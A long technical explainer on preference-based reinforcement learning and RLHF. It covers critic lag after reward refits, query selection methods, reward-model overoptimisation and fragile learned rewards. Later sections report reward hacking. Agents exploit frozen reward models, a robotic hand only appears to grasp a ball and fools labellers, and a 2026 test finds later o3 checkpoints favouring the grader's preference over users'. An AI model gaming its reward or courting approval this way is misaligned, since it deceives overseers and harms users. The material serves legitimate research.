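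$$Q_{\bar\varphi} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,Q_{\bar\varphi} + \tau\,(r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\varphi})$$

Each move of the target network multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - \tau(1-\gamma)$. PEBBLE uses $\tau = 0.005$ and moves the target network at every second critic update, so the factor is 0.99995. With one critic update per step, the target network moves 10,000 times before the next session, which leaves 61% of the gap. The values have risen by only 3.9 out of 10 when the reward changes again.

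This gap is harmless because it affects all actions equally. The critic's estimates of the differences between actions usually settle faster. If an action's effect on later rewards fades by 10% per step, the same calculation gives about 2,500 steps to close half the gap. The slow case matters when one action has lasting consequences, such as a robot falling over and never getting up.

Ibarz and colleagues instead keep the target network fixed for 8,000 steps and then copy the critic into it. Their targets combine at most three steps of reward, so between copies a changed reward can directly affect only the estimates for states up to three steps earlier. A reward 30 steps away would take most of a 100,000-step pass to have its full effect, though some of the effect could arrive sooner because the network generalises between similar states.

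On-policy agents have a milder version of the problem, because their advantage estimates contain some current rewards directly.

In practice the lag seems tolerable. PEBBLE's ten sessions on Walker and Cheetah end after about 200,000 steps. After that the reward is fixed and the critic can catch up. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on fully trained, frozen reward models. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had changed throughout. However, a frozen model has its own weakness, since agents can learn to exploit its errors.

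### Resets and warm starts

If the critic's old values are misleading, the agent could throw them away. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes periodically reinitialising the last few layers of the agent's networks, while keeping the replay buffer, to undo overfitting to early data. With resets, the interquartile mean score of an agent called SPR rose from 0.38 to 0.48. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) also recommends resets for agents that have a replay buffer, but notes that it is unclear which old weights and data are worth keeping.

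Both works deal with ordinary reinforcement learning. A relabelled buffer should work well with resets, because it contains the experience the critic needs to relearn its values under the new reward. But a reset doesn't remove the lag. If a refit raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 per step in the endless task, the correct value rises from 50 to 60. A critic reset to 0 must then raise its estimate by 60, instead of the 10 needed if it had kept its old value. Resetting makes more sense after a large change, when the old values are a worse starting point than fresh ones.

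PEBBLE has one change of this kind, at the end of exploration. According to Cheng and colleagues, it then keeps the policy but resets the critic. They found that performance dropped sharply after the reset on Walker and Quadruped with 30% of the answers wrong. The new critic has only a new, badly trained reward model to learn from.

One solution is to make the change in reward less abrupt by training the reward model during exploration to predict the novelty reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. When the oracle's first answers arrive, the reward model starts from a function that the critic has already been trained on, so the agent can keep the critic, the policy and the reward model. In a test of this method, the drop was smaller and the recovery faster. The method doesn't make the novelty reward any more relevant to the task, so it probably helps by giving the agent time to adjust.

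### Learning rates and smaller reward changes

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest learning rates that don't shrink to zero. To see why, suppose the critic has seen a reward of 0 a hundred times, and the reward then changes to 0.5. A plain average, whose step size shrinks as $1/n$, needs another hundred samples to reach 0.25. With a constant step size of 0.1, seven samples are enough. The drawback is that if the samples are noisy, the constant-step estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 23% of the samples' standard deviation.

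*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) studies this trade-off between responding quickly and averaging out noise. The paper also notes that a critic follows a moving target even in a fixed environment, because the values it estimates change whenever the policy does. This may be why standard algorithms work as well as they do in RLHF. The critic already has to handle drift, and refitting the reward model adds sudden jumps to it.

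Other recent work adjusts the settings during training. In *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026), a scheduler estimates how fast the task is changing and uses the estimate to set the learning rates and the target network's update rate. *Tracking Drift* (2026) sets the entropy bonus in the same way, so that the agent explores more when the environment changes. Its drift signal is noisy, so without limits a spike can destabilise the actor and critic, and a quiet period can make the policy almost deterministic.

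These schedulers have to detect change from noisy signals. In RLHF, the training loop can record exactly when the reward model changes and measure the size of the change during relabelling by comparing each old reward with the new one. After a large change, it could temporarily update the target network faster or raise the entropy bonus. This looks like a natural use of the same idea, but evidence from general reinforcement learning doesn't establish that it would work with learned rewards.

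The critic can become inaccurate even when only the scale of the rewards changes. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses scientific experiments and whose rewards shrink about 500-fold during training. The critic's values become badly wrong even with frequent updates, although the ranking of the actions never changes. In RLHF, normalising the reward model's output prevents most of this drift, but it can't prevent changes in the relative rewards of different actions, which are the reason for asking the oracle again.

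A designer can also limit how much of the reward is open to change. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) splits the reward into a fixed part, which comes from prior knowledge, and a correction learned from preferences:

$$R_\psi(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi(s,a)$$

A refit should disturb the critic less if $r^0$ is roughly right, because the correction can stay small. This benefit disappears when $r^0$ is badly wrong, since the correction then has to be large.

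However, small changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a hand-written reward and corrects it with preferences. The performance of several comparison methods fell or fluctuated as they received more preferences, which the paper attributes to small reward changes that had large effects on the policy. We would expect this when two actions have nearly equal values.

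### Old transitions, new errors

Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with each other, but they are only as accurate as the latest reward model. With 1,400 queries, each comparing two 50-step segments, the oracle judges at most 140,000 steps of PEBBLE's experience, and fewer if segments overlap. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Some old transitions come from behaviour that the policy stopped producing long ago and that later queries may never cover.

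A bad refit therefore damages the whole buffer. If a few wrong answers make the model overrate some early, clumsy behaviour, relabelling raises the reward of every stored example of it, and the critic learns to overvalue it. Keeping the old rewards would reduce the effect of such a mistake, because they average the new model with its predecessors, but it would slow good corrections just as much. Averaging several current reward models, as PEBBLE does with its three, is a safer way to smooth the rewards. The agent can also draw part of each training batch from its newest transitions, a technique called hybrid experience replay, so that old behaviour has less influence on the critic.

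## Which behaviour should the oracle be asked about?

The oracle judges only a small part of the agent's experience, so it matters which segments the agent asks about. Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues name the same ideal, the expected value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the agent. If $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the policy that the agent learns from the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the value of comparing $\sigma^1$ with $\sigma^2$ is

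$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[J\big(\pi_{\mathcal{D} \cup \{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\}}\big)\Big] - J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$$

Here $J$ is the expected true return, and the average covers the answers $y$ that the oracle might give.

This value can be zero even when the answer changes the reward model. In the three-state example, the oracle first preferred the route through M, and then judged $c$ in M and $c$ in L to be tied. If it had preferred $c$ in L instead, the M route would be worth 0.27 and the L route −0.27 after one gradient step of size 1. The M route would have stayed ahead whatever the oracle answered, so the second query couldn't have changed the best policy.

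Computing the value exactly is impractical because the agent would have to train a policy for every possible answer to every candidate query. Choosing 140 queries from 1,400 candidates would take 2,800 training runs with two possible answers per query, and more if ties were allowed. The agent would also have to estimate each policy's true return without knowing the true reward.

### Uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling

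Uniform sampling picks pairs of segments at random. Disagreement sampling uses several reward models to predict which segment the oracle will prefer, then picks the pairs where their predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues draw ten candidate pairs for every pair they show the oracle. Entropy sampling, which Lee and colleagues added in PEBBLE, picks the pairs where the predicted probability that the oracle prefers a given segment is closest to 50%.

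For three candidate pairs, the table shows each model's predicted probability that the oracle prefers the first segment, and the entropy of the average prediction.

| Pair | Three predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.73, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Disagreement sampling picks pair A, while entropy sampling can't distinguish pair A from pair B. In pair B, all three models rate the segments as about equally good. If they are right, the answer is close to random and teaches the agent almost nothing. In pair A, either answer contradicts one of the models. If the oracle prefers the first segment, the third model's error is 0.88 and the first model's is 0.12, so training mostly corrects the third.

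Experimental results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting queries by disagreement, a criterion they call a crude approximation, performed worse than random selection on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit on Atari. Lee and colleagues got better results from both disagreement and entropy on Quadruped, but no gain on Walker or Cheetah. The selection method made little difference on easy manipulation tasks such as Drawer Close, but the two uncertainty-based methods generally did better on the other manipulation tasks. Task difficulty may partly explain these differences, but it doesn't explain the Atari result.

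### Query-policy misalignment

Disagreement and entropy measure the reward model's uncertainty, whether or not reducing it would help the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that selection methods often fail to beat random choice because the segments they select tend to lie outside the current policy's visitation distribution. The oracle's answers about those segments may improve the reward model overall, but they do little to help the agent choose between the actions it faces now.

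They illustrate this with a point that starts at (1, 1) and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move by at most 1 along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. A synthetic oracle compares five-step segments by their distance from the goal, and the agent can make only eight queries. With uniform or disagreement sampling, PEBBLE's queries typically fell outside the area the policy was visiting. The agent learned faster when it instead queried the oracle about its most recent segments. The resulting reward model differed from the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly.

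An eight-query experiment in a toy world is weak evidence, so Hu and colleagues also ran experiments on Walker and Cheetah. The current policy assigned a low likelihood to the segments in PEBBLE's queries. Selecting recent segments instead, with no other change to the algorithm, raised this likelihood and clearly improved returns. This is better evidence for their explanation because it isolates the choice of queries.

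On most tasks, the full method, QPA, picks queries at random from the latest 10 trajectories, while PEBBLE's query store in the same experiments holds 100. On Walker, about 20 episodes pass between sessions, so all 10 trajectories were collected after the last refit. QPA also needs only one reward model, because it doesn't measure disagreement. Making the store smaller still doesn't always help, perhaps because the segments become too similar.

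QPA also uses hybrid experience replay, which draws half of each training batch from the whole replay buffer and half from the recent trajectories. If the buffer holds 200,000 transitions and 10,000 of them are recent, the agent trains on a recent transition about 21 times as often as on an old one. Once the oracle has answered its last query, QPA goes back to uniform replay.

Hu and colleagues use an error bound like Cheng and colleagues' to justify combining the two techniques. Queries about recent behaviour should reduce the reward model's errors in the states the current policy visits, and hybrid replay should reduce the critic's own errors there. But the bound only concerns how accurately the critic evaluates the current policy, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a better one.

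In the benchmark results below, the first four rows are average returns and the last two are success rates. The oracle was synthetic and made no errors.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
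| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA beat PEBBLE in all 15 reported combinations of task and budget. The individual gaps are less certain, because each average covers only five runs and the runs varied a lot. On Quadruped, for example, the standard deviation was about 300 for both methods. QPA also uses each answer to label 20 pairs of shorter snippets, so these results don't measure the effect of query selection alone. When the researchers added the components to PEBBLE one at a time, selecting recent segments helped, and adding hybrid replay helped further. The snippets usually helped too. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah with 100 answers from two people, both of them researchers on the paper.

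Hu and colleagues also tested including older data in the queries. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories, and performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that sampling the whole buffer finds valuable behaviour only by chance. However, the buffer contains only what the agent has already done, so this experiment doesn't test the value of asking about new behaviour.

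### The case for unfamiliar behaviour

A reward model can't reliably value behaviour that the oracle has never judged. Suppose an early wrong answer has taught the agent in the three-state example to choose $a$ 99% of the time. The chance that at least one of its last ten runs goes through M is only about 10%. Almost every query about recent behaviour would therefore compare two identical runs through L, and the oracle could only call them a tie. The early random runs in $\mathcal{B}$ include many through M, so a query about those could correct the mistake.

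*PB$^2$* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows QPA getting stuck in a similar way. In the paper's navigation task, the first four answers led the reward model to favour the upper left of the map, although the highest true reward was elsewhere. After 20 answers, the QPA agent was still in the wrong region.

PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the predicted reward. The other two maximise

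$$R_\psi(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is a separate network's estimate of the probability that agent $i$ produced state $s$. The second term rewards an agent for going where the others don't. An agent loses this bonus when its predicted return falls below 90% of the anchor's, which discourages differences that make it much worse at the task. The oracle then compares segments from different agents. In the navigation task, this variety led PB² to the high-reward region.

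Averages over five runs are less one-sided. With four answers in the navigation task, PB² had a return of −211 and QPA had −406, the worst of five methods. With ten answers, QPA had the best return, −112, and PB² had −127. In a maze task, PB² was the worst method with 8 answers and the best with 20.

Variety helped more when the oracle was unreliable. On simulated robots, PB² and QPA performed about equally with a perfect oracle. Driss and colleagues then had the oracle answer at random whenever two segments' returns were within 10% of each other. On Walker, PB² reached about 750, against 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This is probably because segments from a single policy tend to resemble each other, so more of the answers are random.

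The same paper gives a reason to doubt disagreement sampling. In one baseline, three agents each followed a different reward model from an ensemble, without the bonus for variety. This baseline did about as well as QPA on the robot tasks. Driss and colleagues conclude that the models in such ensembles quickly become alike. If so, three models can agree about a segment even when none has learned how the oracle would judge it.

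These results can be reconciled with Hu and colleagues'. PB² also queries the oracle about its current policies' behaviour, but it has three policies and makes them behave differently. So a method can keep its queries recent and still explore, provided that the agent's recent behaviour is varied. Hu and colleagues also distinguish exploration in choosing queries from exploration in choosing actions, and QPA did worse when they removed SAC's entropy bonus.

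### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE's initial exploration phase looks for new states before the oracle has answered anything, so it can't take the oracle's preferences into account. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, which keeps exploring during training and aims at states where the reward models disagree. The agent trains on

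$$\bar{R}_\psi(s,a) + \beta_t\, \mathrm{sd}_\psi(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\bar{R}_\psi$ is the average of three reward models and $\mathrm{sd}_\psi$ is their standard deviation. This uses the same signal as disagreement sampling, but to change what the agent does rather than which segments the oracle sees. After each refit, the agent relabels both the reward and the bonus in the replay buffer.

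With $\beta_0 = 0.05$, the bonus is small. If three reward models score a step at −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, their average is 0.1 and the bonus adds 0.02. But a bonus of 0.02 at every step adds 2 to the critic's value when $\gamma = 0.99$, which can decide between two courses of action. The bonus fades as $\beta_t$ shrinks. At the slowest decay rate that Liang and colleagues tried, $\beta_t$ halves about every 69,000 steps.

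Adding RUNE to PEBBLE raised the success rate on most of the manipulation tasks tested, or matched it where PEBBLE already succeeded every time. With 500 answers, the rate rose from 0.86 to 0.99 on Window Close and from 0.8 to 1 on Door Close. PEBBLE's standard deviation on Door Close was 0.4, which is what four successful runs and one complete failure would give, so a single run may account for the whole difference. Adding RUNE to the PPO version raised success on Button Press from 0.46 to 0.64 with 20,000 answers. On Door Open, RUNE also brought the learned reward closer to the true one, as measured by EPIC distance. This supports the claim that visiting uncertain states improves the reward model, although other exploration bonuses, such as rewards for novel states, also sped up learning.

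### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, choose pairs that should be easy for people to compare. They keep candidates in which the robot's hand moves a lot, then pick pairs in which it moves in different directions. They also give the agent a bonus for reaching rarely visited states that people seem to like, based on the preference data. On six manipulation tasks, average success after a million steps was 53% for both PEBBLE and QPA, and 60% for RUNE. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised its average to 86%, and adding it to Meta-Reward-Net gave 97%.

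QPA's advantage over PEBBLE disappeared in this test. QPA did much better on Handle Press (80% against 42%) and much worse on Window Close (26% against 60%). SENIOR's large gains can't come from easier judging, because the synthetic oracle never made a mistake. Segments with clear movement may contain more information about the task, and the exploration bonus probably helps too.

In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan ahead. The planner adds bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value. To choose queries, the agent ranks pairs from the whole replay buffer and favours those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On ten manipulation tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 76% for UBP2, 61% for RUNE and 63% for the same planner without the bonuses or the query rule.

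Nabail and colleagues also tested the method with one component removed at a time. Without the reward-uncertainty bonus, RUNE's central idea, the average barely changed, at 75.5%. It fell to 69.3% without the query rule and to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment. So RUNE's bonus may add little once an agent explores in other ways. The success of the query rule also suggests that old data can still be useful if the agent searches it for promising behaviour instead of sampling at random. However, the researchers didn't compare their rule with selection from recent trajectories.

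Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also treat exploration and query selection as separate problems. Their algorithm explores by adding randomness, collects a batch of trajectory pairs, and uses experimental design theory to pick the most informative comparisons.

For language models, the benefit of choosing queries carefully depends on how many oracle answers are available and what the researchers measure. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests selection rules on people's preferences between chatbot responses. D-optimal design, which picks queries to shrink the overall uncertainty in the model's parameters, did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. A rule that combines the two criteria did best throughout. However, the test measured how accurately a reward model predicts preferences, not the quality of a policy trained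 with it.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies how to train the language model itself with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. It compares choosing queries at random with a two-stage rule that selects them first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward between responses. As the title suggests, the two-stage rule does not clearly improve on random choice. The current model writes all the candidate responses in this setting, so even a random query is about the policy's current behaviour.

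## Why keep asking the oracle while the policy trains?

Training changes the policy's behaviour, so oracle answers collected beforehand would cover only behaviour from before training. Collecting all the answers first, fitting the reward model once and then training the policy would be simpler, though. Nobody would have to be on hand during training, and the reward would stay fixed, so the buffer and the critic would never go out of date.

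### How training exposes the reward model's errors

Suppose the agent in the three-state example has a third action in S, $d$, which leads to a new state N. As in L and M, the only action in N is $c$, which ends the episode. By chance, none of the runs the oracle judged went through N. The reward model still produces rewards for $d$ in S and $c$ in N. If it is a neural network, these rewards depend on its initial weights and on what it learned about other states. Say each is 0.8, so the whole route is worth 1.6, while the M route is worth 1 after the first gradient step. Training will then move the policy towards N, even if the oracle would rank that route last.

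The opposite error would be harmless here. If the reward model had scored the N route at −1.6, the agent would have avoided a route that is bad anyway. Training favours whatever the reward model scores highest, so overestimating bad behaviour does the most damage.

If the oracle keeps answering, the mistake doesn't last long. The new runs through N enter $\mathcal{B}$, and a later query compares one of them with a run through M. The reward model gives a probability of 0.35 that the oracle will prefer the run through M, but the oracle does prefer it. One gradient step of size 1 then raises the predicted reward of the M route to 2.3 and lowers that of the N route to 0.3.

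Underestimates are harder to correct. If N were the best route but the reward model scored it at −1.6, the policy would avoid it, so the agent would still need to explore to discover the error.

Even ordinary noise in the reward model makes a policy look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, behaviour with a predicted reward of $x$ has an average true reward of

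$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,x$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the error. If the errors vary as much as the true rewards do, only half of any predicted improvement is real. But the true reward still rises with the predicted one, so this kind of noise can't explain a policy that gets worse as its score improves. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift for that. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

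### Early answers and frozen reward models

Christiano and colleagues tested the simpler procedure of collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. They used 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games, and the agents did poorly. The researchers think the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's visitation distribution changed during training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies repeating the same moves. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones.

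This is good evidence against labelling only untrained behaviour, but a fixed set of labels that also covers skilled play might still work. Ibarz and colleagues came closer to testing that. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run after it had learned from labels collected throughout training. Then they used it to train a new agent from scratch.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning from new labels, which averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points. With the frozen reward models, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agents had learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many labelled pairs were ties between two clips without any reward, and the reward model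 had less to learn from.

Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent kept exploiting the reward model's errors only when the reward model was frozen. When the oracle kept providing labels, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if some labels were wrong. But once an exploit made up a noticeable share of the agent's behaviour, it also appeared in the queries, and the oracle could mark it as bad.

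### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how the true reward rises and then falls as a policy trains on a fixed reward model. Their policies were language models. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, played the part of the oracle, and smaller reward models learned from its answers. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and defined $d$ as its square root. For reinforcement learning, the gold model's score followed

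$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond that point, further training lowers the true reward even though the predicted reward keeps rising. A penalty on the KL divergence didn't raise the peak. In their experiments it had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

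They also used the formula to predict what refitting would achieve. If $k$ reward models each guide the policy over a distance of $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the final score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $k$ rounds, the peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable reward. Gao and colleagues expected this scaling to fail for large $k$ and left testing it to others.

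Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran that test over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the oracle. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted the policy from its original weights. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

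The generic loop continues training the current policy instead of restarting it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this partly to a loss of entropy. A policy that has become nearly deterministic is slow to respond to a corrected reward, as in the earlier example with a 99% probability.

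Ibarz and colleagues' agents also continued from their current weights, but they recovered. One reason may be that Ibarz and colleagues brought their reward model up to date every 100,000 steps in a run of 50 million, whereas Wolf and colleagues let the policy train well past its peak before each refit. If so, it matters that new answers arrive before the policy settles on an exploit. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

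Another option is to collect more answers at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much this helps when all the labelled responses come from one fixed policy. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 synthetic comparisons. They then had each model pick the best of $n$ responses, for $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any $n$. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

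In their smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting the policy move further helps only as far as the comparisons can support. The derivation assumes that earlier answers don't influence which comparisons come next, so the limit doesn't apply to the RLHF loop. The experiment suggests that asking about new behaviour is more useful than asking more about old behaviour, but it didn't compare the two.

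*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes better use of old answers by retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current policy would be likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. But reweighting can't supply information about behaviour missing from the dataset, so if no judged run goes through N, it can't correct the reward for N.

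### A reward model that works for only one agent

Continuing to ask the oracle can produce a good policy without producing a good reward function. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed this by extending Ibarz and colleagues' test. They ran the loop with a synthetic oracle, froze the final reward model and trained new, randomly initialised agents on it. If the reward model had captured the task, the new agents should have done about as well as the original one.

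Their continuous-control task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds and varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds. Total training ranged from 1 million steps (20,000 per round) to 8 million (160,000 per round). For each setting, they ran the loop ten times and trained five new agents on each final reward model. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents perform worse.

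McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels are responsible. In an 8-million-step run, most of the labelled segments showed high-reward behaviour, while those in a 1-million-step run were spread more evenly. A reward model trained mostly on good running may have little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent needs but the original agent no longer does. The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the labels independently of the training time. In a small grid world, longer training didn't harm the new agents in the same way.

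A second grid world shows a different cause more directly. Its 20 × 20 cells form two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents learned to stay there, so the oracle judged few segments from the outside room. The reward model's values for the outside room were largely arbitrary, and some were higher than any reward inside.

The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward model directly, instead of training new agents by trial and error. This calculation takes every cell into account, including those the original agent rarely visited. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents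 performed about equally well either way, so the problem wasn't visible in their scores.

Averaging reward models helps because a new policy moves toward the highest error. If the errors in about 200 outside cells are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the largest will be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the rewards inside. The benefit depends on the models making different errors, so it may be smaller on the robot tasks of Driss and colleagues, who concluded that the models in an ensemble quickly become alike on those tasks. Ibarz and colleagues used a single model, and nobody has tested whether an ensemble would have prevented their failures.

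A fragile reward model may not matter to someone who only wants the trained policy, but it does if they later want to train a larger network or a different algorithm on the same reward. The fragility also complicates the advice to ask mainly about recent behaviour, because those queries help the current policy most but give the reward model less information about other behaviour.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

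*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results from retraining. In each round, its method trains a policy on $r^0 + g$, the hand-written reward plus a learned correction. The oracle then compares that policy's trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, which can be mediocre. If the trained policy has found an exploit, the comparison is likely to reveal it.

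The oracle's answers don't determine where the correction should go. In one test environment, $r^0$ rewards the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and self-driving cars learn to block a slip road so that nobody can merge. Suppose $r^0$ gives this trajectory a return of 8 and an ordinary one 5, and the oracle prefers the ordinary one. The correction could lower the first return by more than 3 or raise the second by more than 3. Raising the second could reward mediocre driving, so the method favours the first option by minimising

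$$L_{\text{pref}}(r^0 + g) + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to the reward along a trajectory. The second term averages over pairs that $r^0$ already ranks correctly and discourages changes to either trajectory's reward. The third term covers pairs that $r^0$ ranks wrongly and discourages changes to the better trajectory's reward. The weights on these two terms shrink over the rounds, so the method can still raise rewards if fitting the oracle's answers requires it.

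The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, with simulated labels and three runs per setting. By the end of the query budget, the method had matched or beaten every comparison method in all four environments. New policies trained on the repaired rewards for the first three tasks were close to optimal. Training them for longer than the repair took gave the same or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on insulin dosing eventually deteriorated. The paper recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

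These results are more encouraging than McKinney and colleagues' but don't contradict them. A hand-written reward gives reasonable values in many states that the oracle never judged, and the reference policy keeps a second kind of behaviour in the comparisons. Either of these, or the tasks themselves, could explain the difference. The insulin result shows that a reward function can pass one retraining test and still contain errors that a longer search will find.

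### Cost, delay and mistakes the oracle can't see

Labels are affordable when the task is easy to judge. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, their full schedule of 6,800 takes about nine hours. Organising the work is harder than paying for it, because the labelling has to be spread over the whole run. With human labellers, answers arrived about every six hours, and 500 passes at that pace take about ten days. Labels cost more for tasks such as pandemic policy, which need expert judges, and the reward-repair study used simulated labels because real ones would have been too expensive.

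When labels arrive late, the policy has more time to exploit errors in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues' agents took about 1.2 million steps between batches of human labels, and their buffer held a million transitions. An agent that found a loophole just after one batch could therefore have filled the buffer with transitions exploiting it before the next batch arrived. Uneven labelling causes a related problem, because if a contractor answers many queries at once and then stops, the labels mostly cover what the agent was doing at that time. Christiano and colleagues attribute their Hopper agent's irregular progress to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

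Asking the oracle more often doesn't help if the policy's behaviour fools it. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If a labeller watches the video and approves, each new query about this behaviour raises its reward further. The labeller would need better information, such as a second camera angle.

People can also encourage the wrong behaviour without being deceived. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. They may have meant to guide it towards the goal, but agents trained on the learned reward got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

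The experiments on early labels, frozen models, repeated rounds and reward repair all used synthetic oracles whose answers came from the true reward, sometimes with random errors. These experiments are good evidence that fresh answers correct the reward model's mistakes, but they can't show how often people approve of behaviour that only looks right.

A capable policy might also learn to seek approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test for this. The test teaches a model that its grader prefers one thing and its users another, then checks which preference the model follows. Højmark and colleagues applied such a test to versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more than the earlier ones did.

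## Is the loop guaranteed to reach a good policy?

No, the loop as written can converge to the wrong policy. In the three-state example, this happens if the agent always takes the L route and asks only about recent runs, because every answer is then a tie and neither the reward model nor the policy changes again.

A guarantee therefore needs extra assumptions. Researchers have proved that some versions of the loop converge and that others approach the best policy, but the assumptions in these proofs don't hold for the generic algorithm when it uses neural networks.

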